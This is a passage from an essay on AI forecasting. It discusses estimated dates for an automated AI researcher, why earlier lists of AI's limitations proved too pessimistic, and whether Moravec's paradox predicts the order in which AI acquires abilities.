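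Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends in several measures, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the AI researcher. Several of these methods draw on the same few reports about Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. METR's estimate is also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's share of the speed-up would be only about 1.2.

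Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 in a debate that Patel published in late November. His median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so part of the disagreement is about how long after such a researcher full automation would come. A trend in research speed is not enough to settle this if some jobs need an ability that research has barely begun to produce.

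### Why the lists were too pessimistic

The lists of the 2010s were mostly right about what AI lacked. Their main error was the prediction that each gap would need its own new idea. Three explanations for this error fit the evidence, some better than others.

One reason is that the gaps had a common remedy, which was training on huge amounts of text. This brought language understanding, everyday knowledge, learning from examples in a prompt and a good deal of causal knowledge, which explains why so many gaps on the lists closed within a few years of each other. It is probably the most important of the three reasons.

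Another explanation is that AI could do without some of the breakthroughs the lists named. Language models learned high-level actions from text instead of discovering them, and they need few examples for a new task because they have already been trained on so much text. This explains less, because AI can skip a breakthrough this way only where people have already recorded what it needs.

The third is that the idea already existed but nobody had recognised its importance. The transformer was seven months old when Marcus published his ten limits, and more than two years old when Russell's book came out. A list of ideas still to come is too long if one of them is already in print. Brooks allowed for this when he predicted that the paper behind the next big thing had already appeared, though he couldn't say which one.

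Defenders of the lists are right that scaling alone was not enough. Models needed reinforcement learning on checkable answers before they could solve hard new problems, and that was a new idea, if a small one. But researchers found it within about five years of GPT-3 by combining existing methods, which gives little support to the view that such ideas are far off.

The lists may also have helped bring about the progress that made them obsolete, so it may be unfair to judge them only as forecasts. There is some evidence for this. Lake's group worked on both the complaint that AI learned poorly from few examples and the tests of that ability, which other researchers then used to develop meta-learning. DeepMind's work on forgetting also began from a stated gap. But GPT-3 learned from examples without the special training used in meta-learning, and developers still mostly retrain their models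 instead of using DeepMind's method. The lists seem to have helped produce better tests more often than solutions.

### Moravec's paradox

Many list writers found gaps by looking for things that people do easily and machines do badly. In 1988 Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution spent far longer on seeing and moving than on abstract thought. If so, forecasters could predict the order in which AI will acquire abilities.

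The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 easy for both people and machines, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people and 100 easy only for machines. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both, because they are solved, and the ones that are hard for both, because they look hopeless. In the remaining 200, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

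Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, has a mixed record. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before robots could tie shoelaces reliably. But machines learned to recognise photographs and speech in the early 2010s, and to answer everyday questions by about 2023, well before they could do original mathematics. All three tasks come easily to people, so the paradox would have put them after mathematics.

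Two other features predict the order better: how much recorded data shows people using an ability, and whether a program can check the results. The internet has plenty of photographs, speech and text, but very little data about what fingers feel. Programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, and models improved fastest in these fields once developers started training them on checked answers. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight, though Marcus's 2024 remark about verification came close to identifying it.
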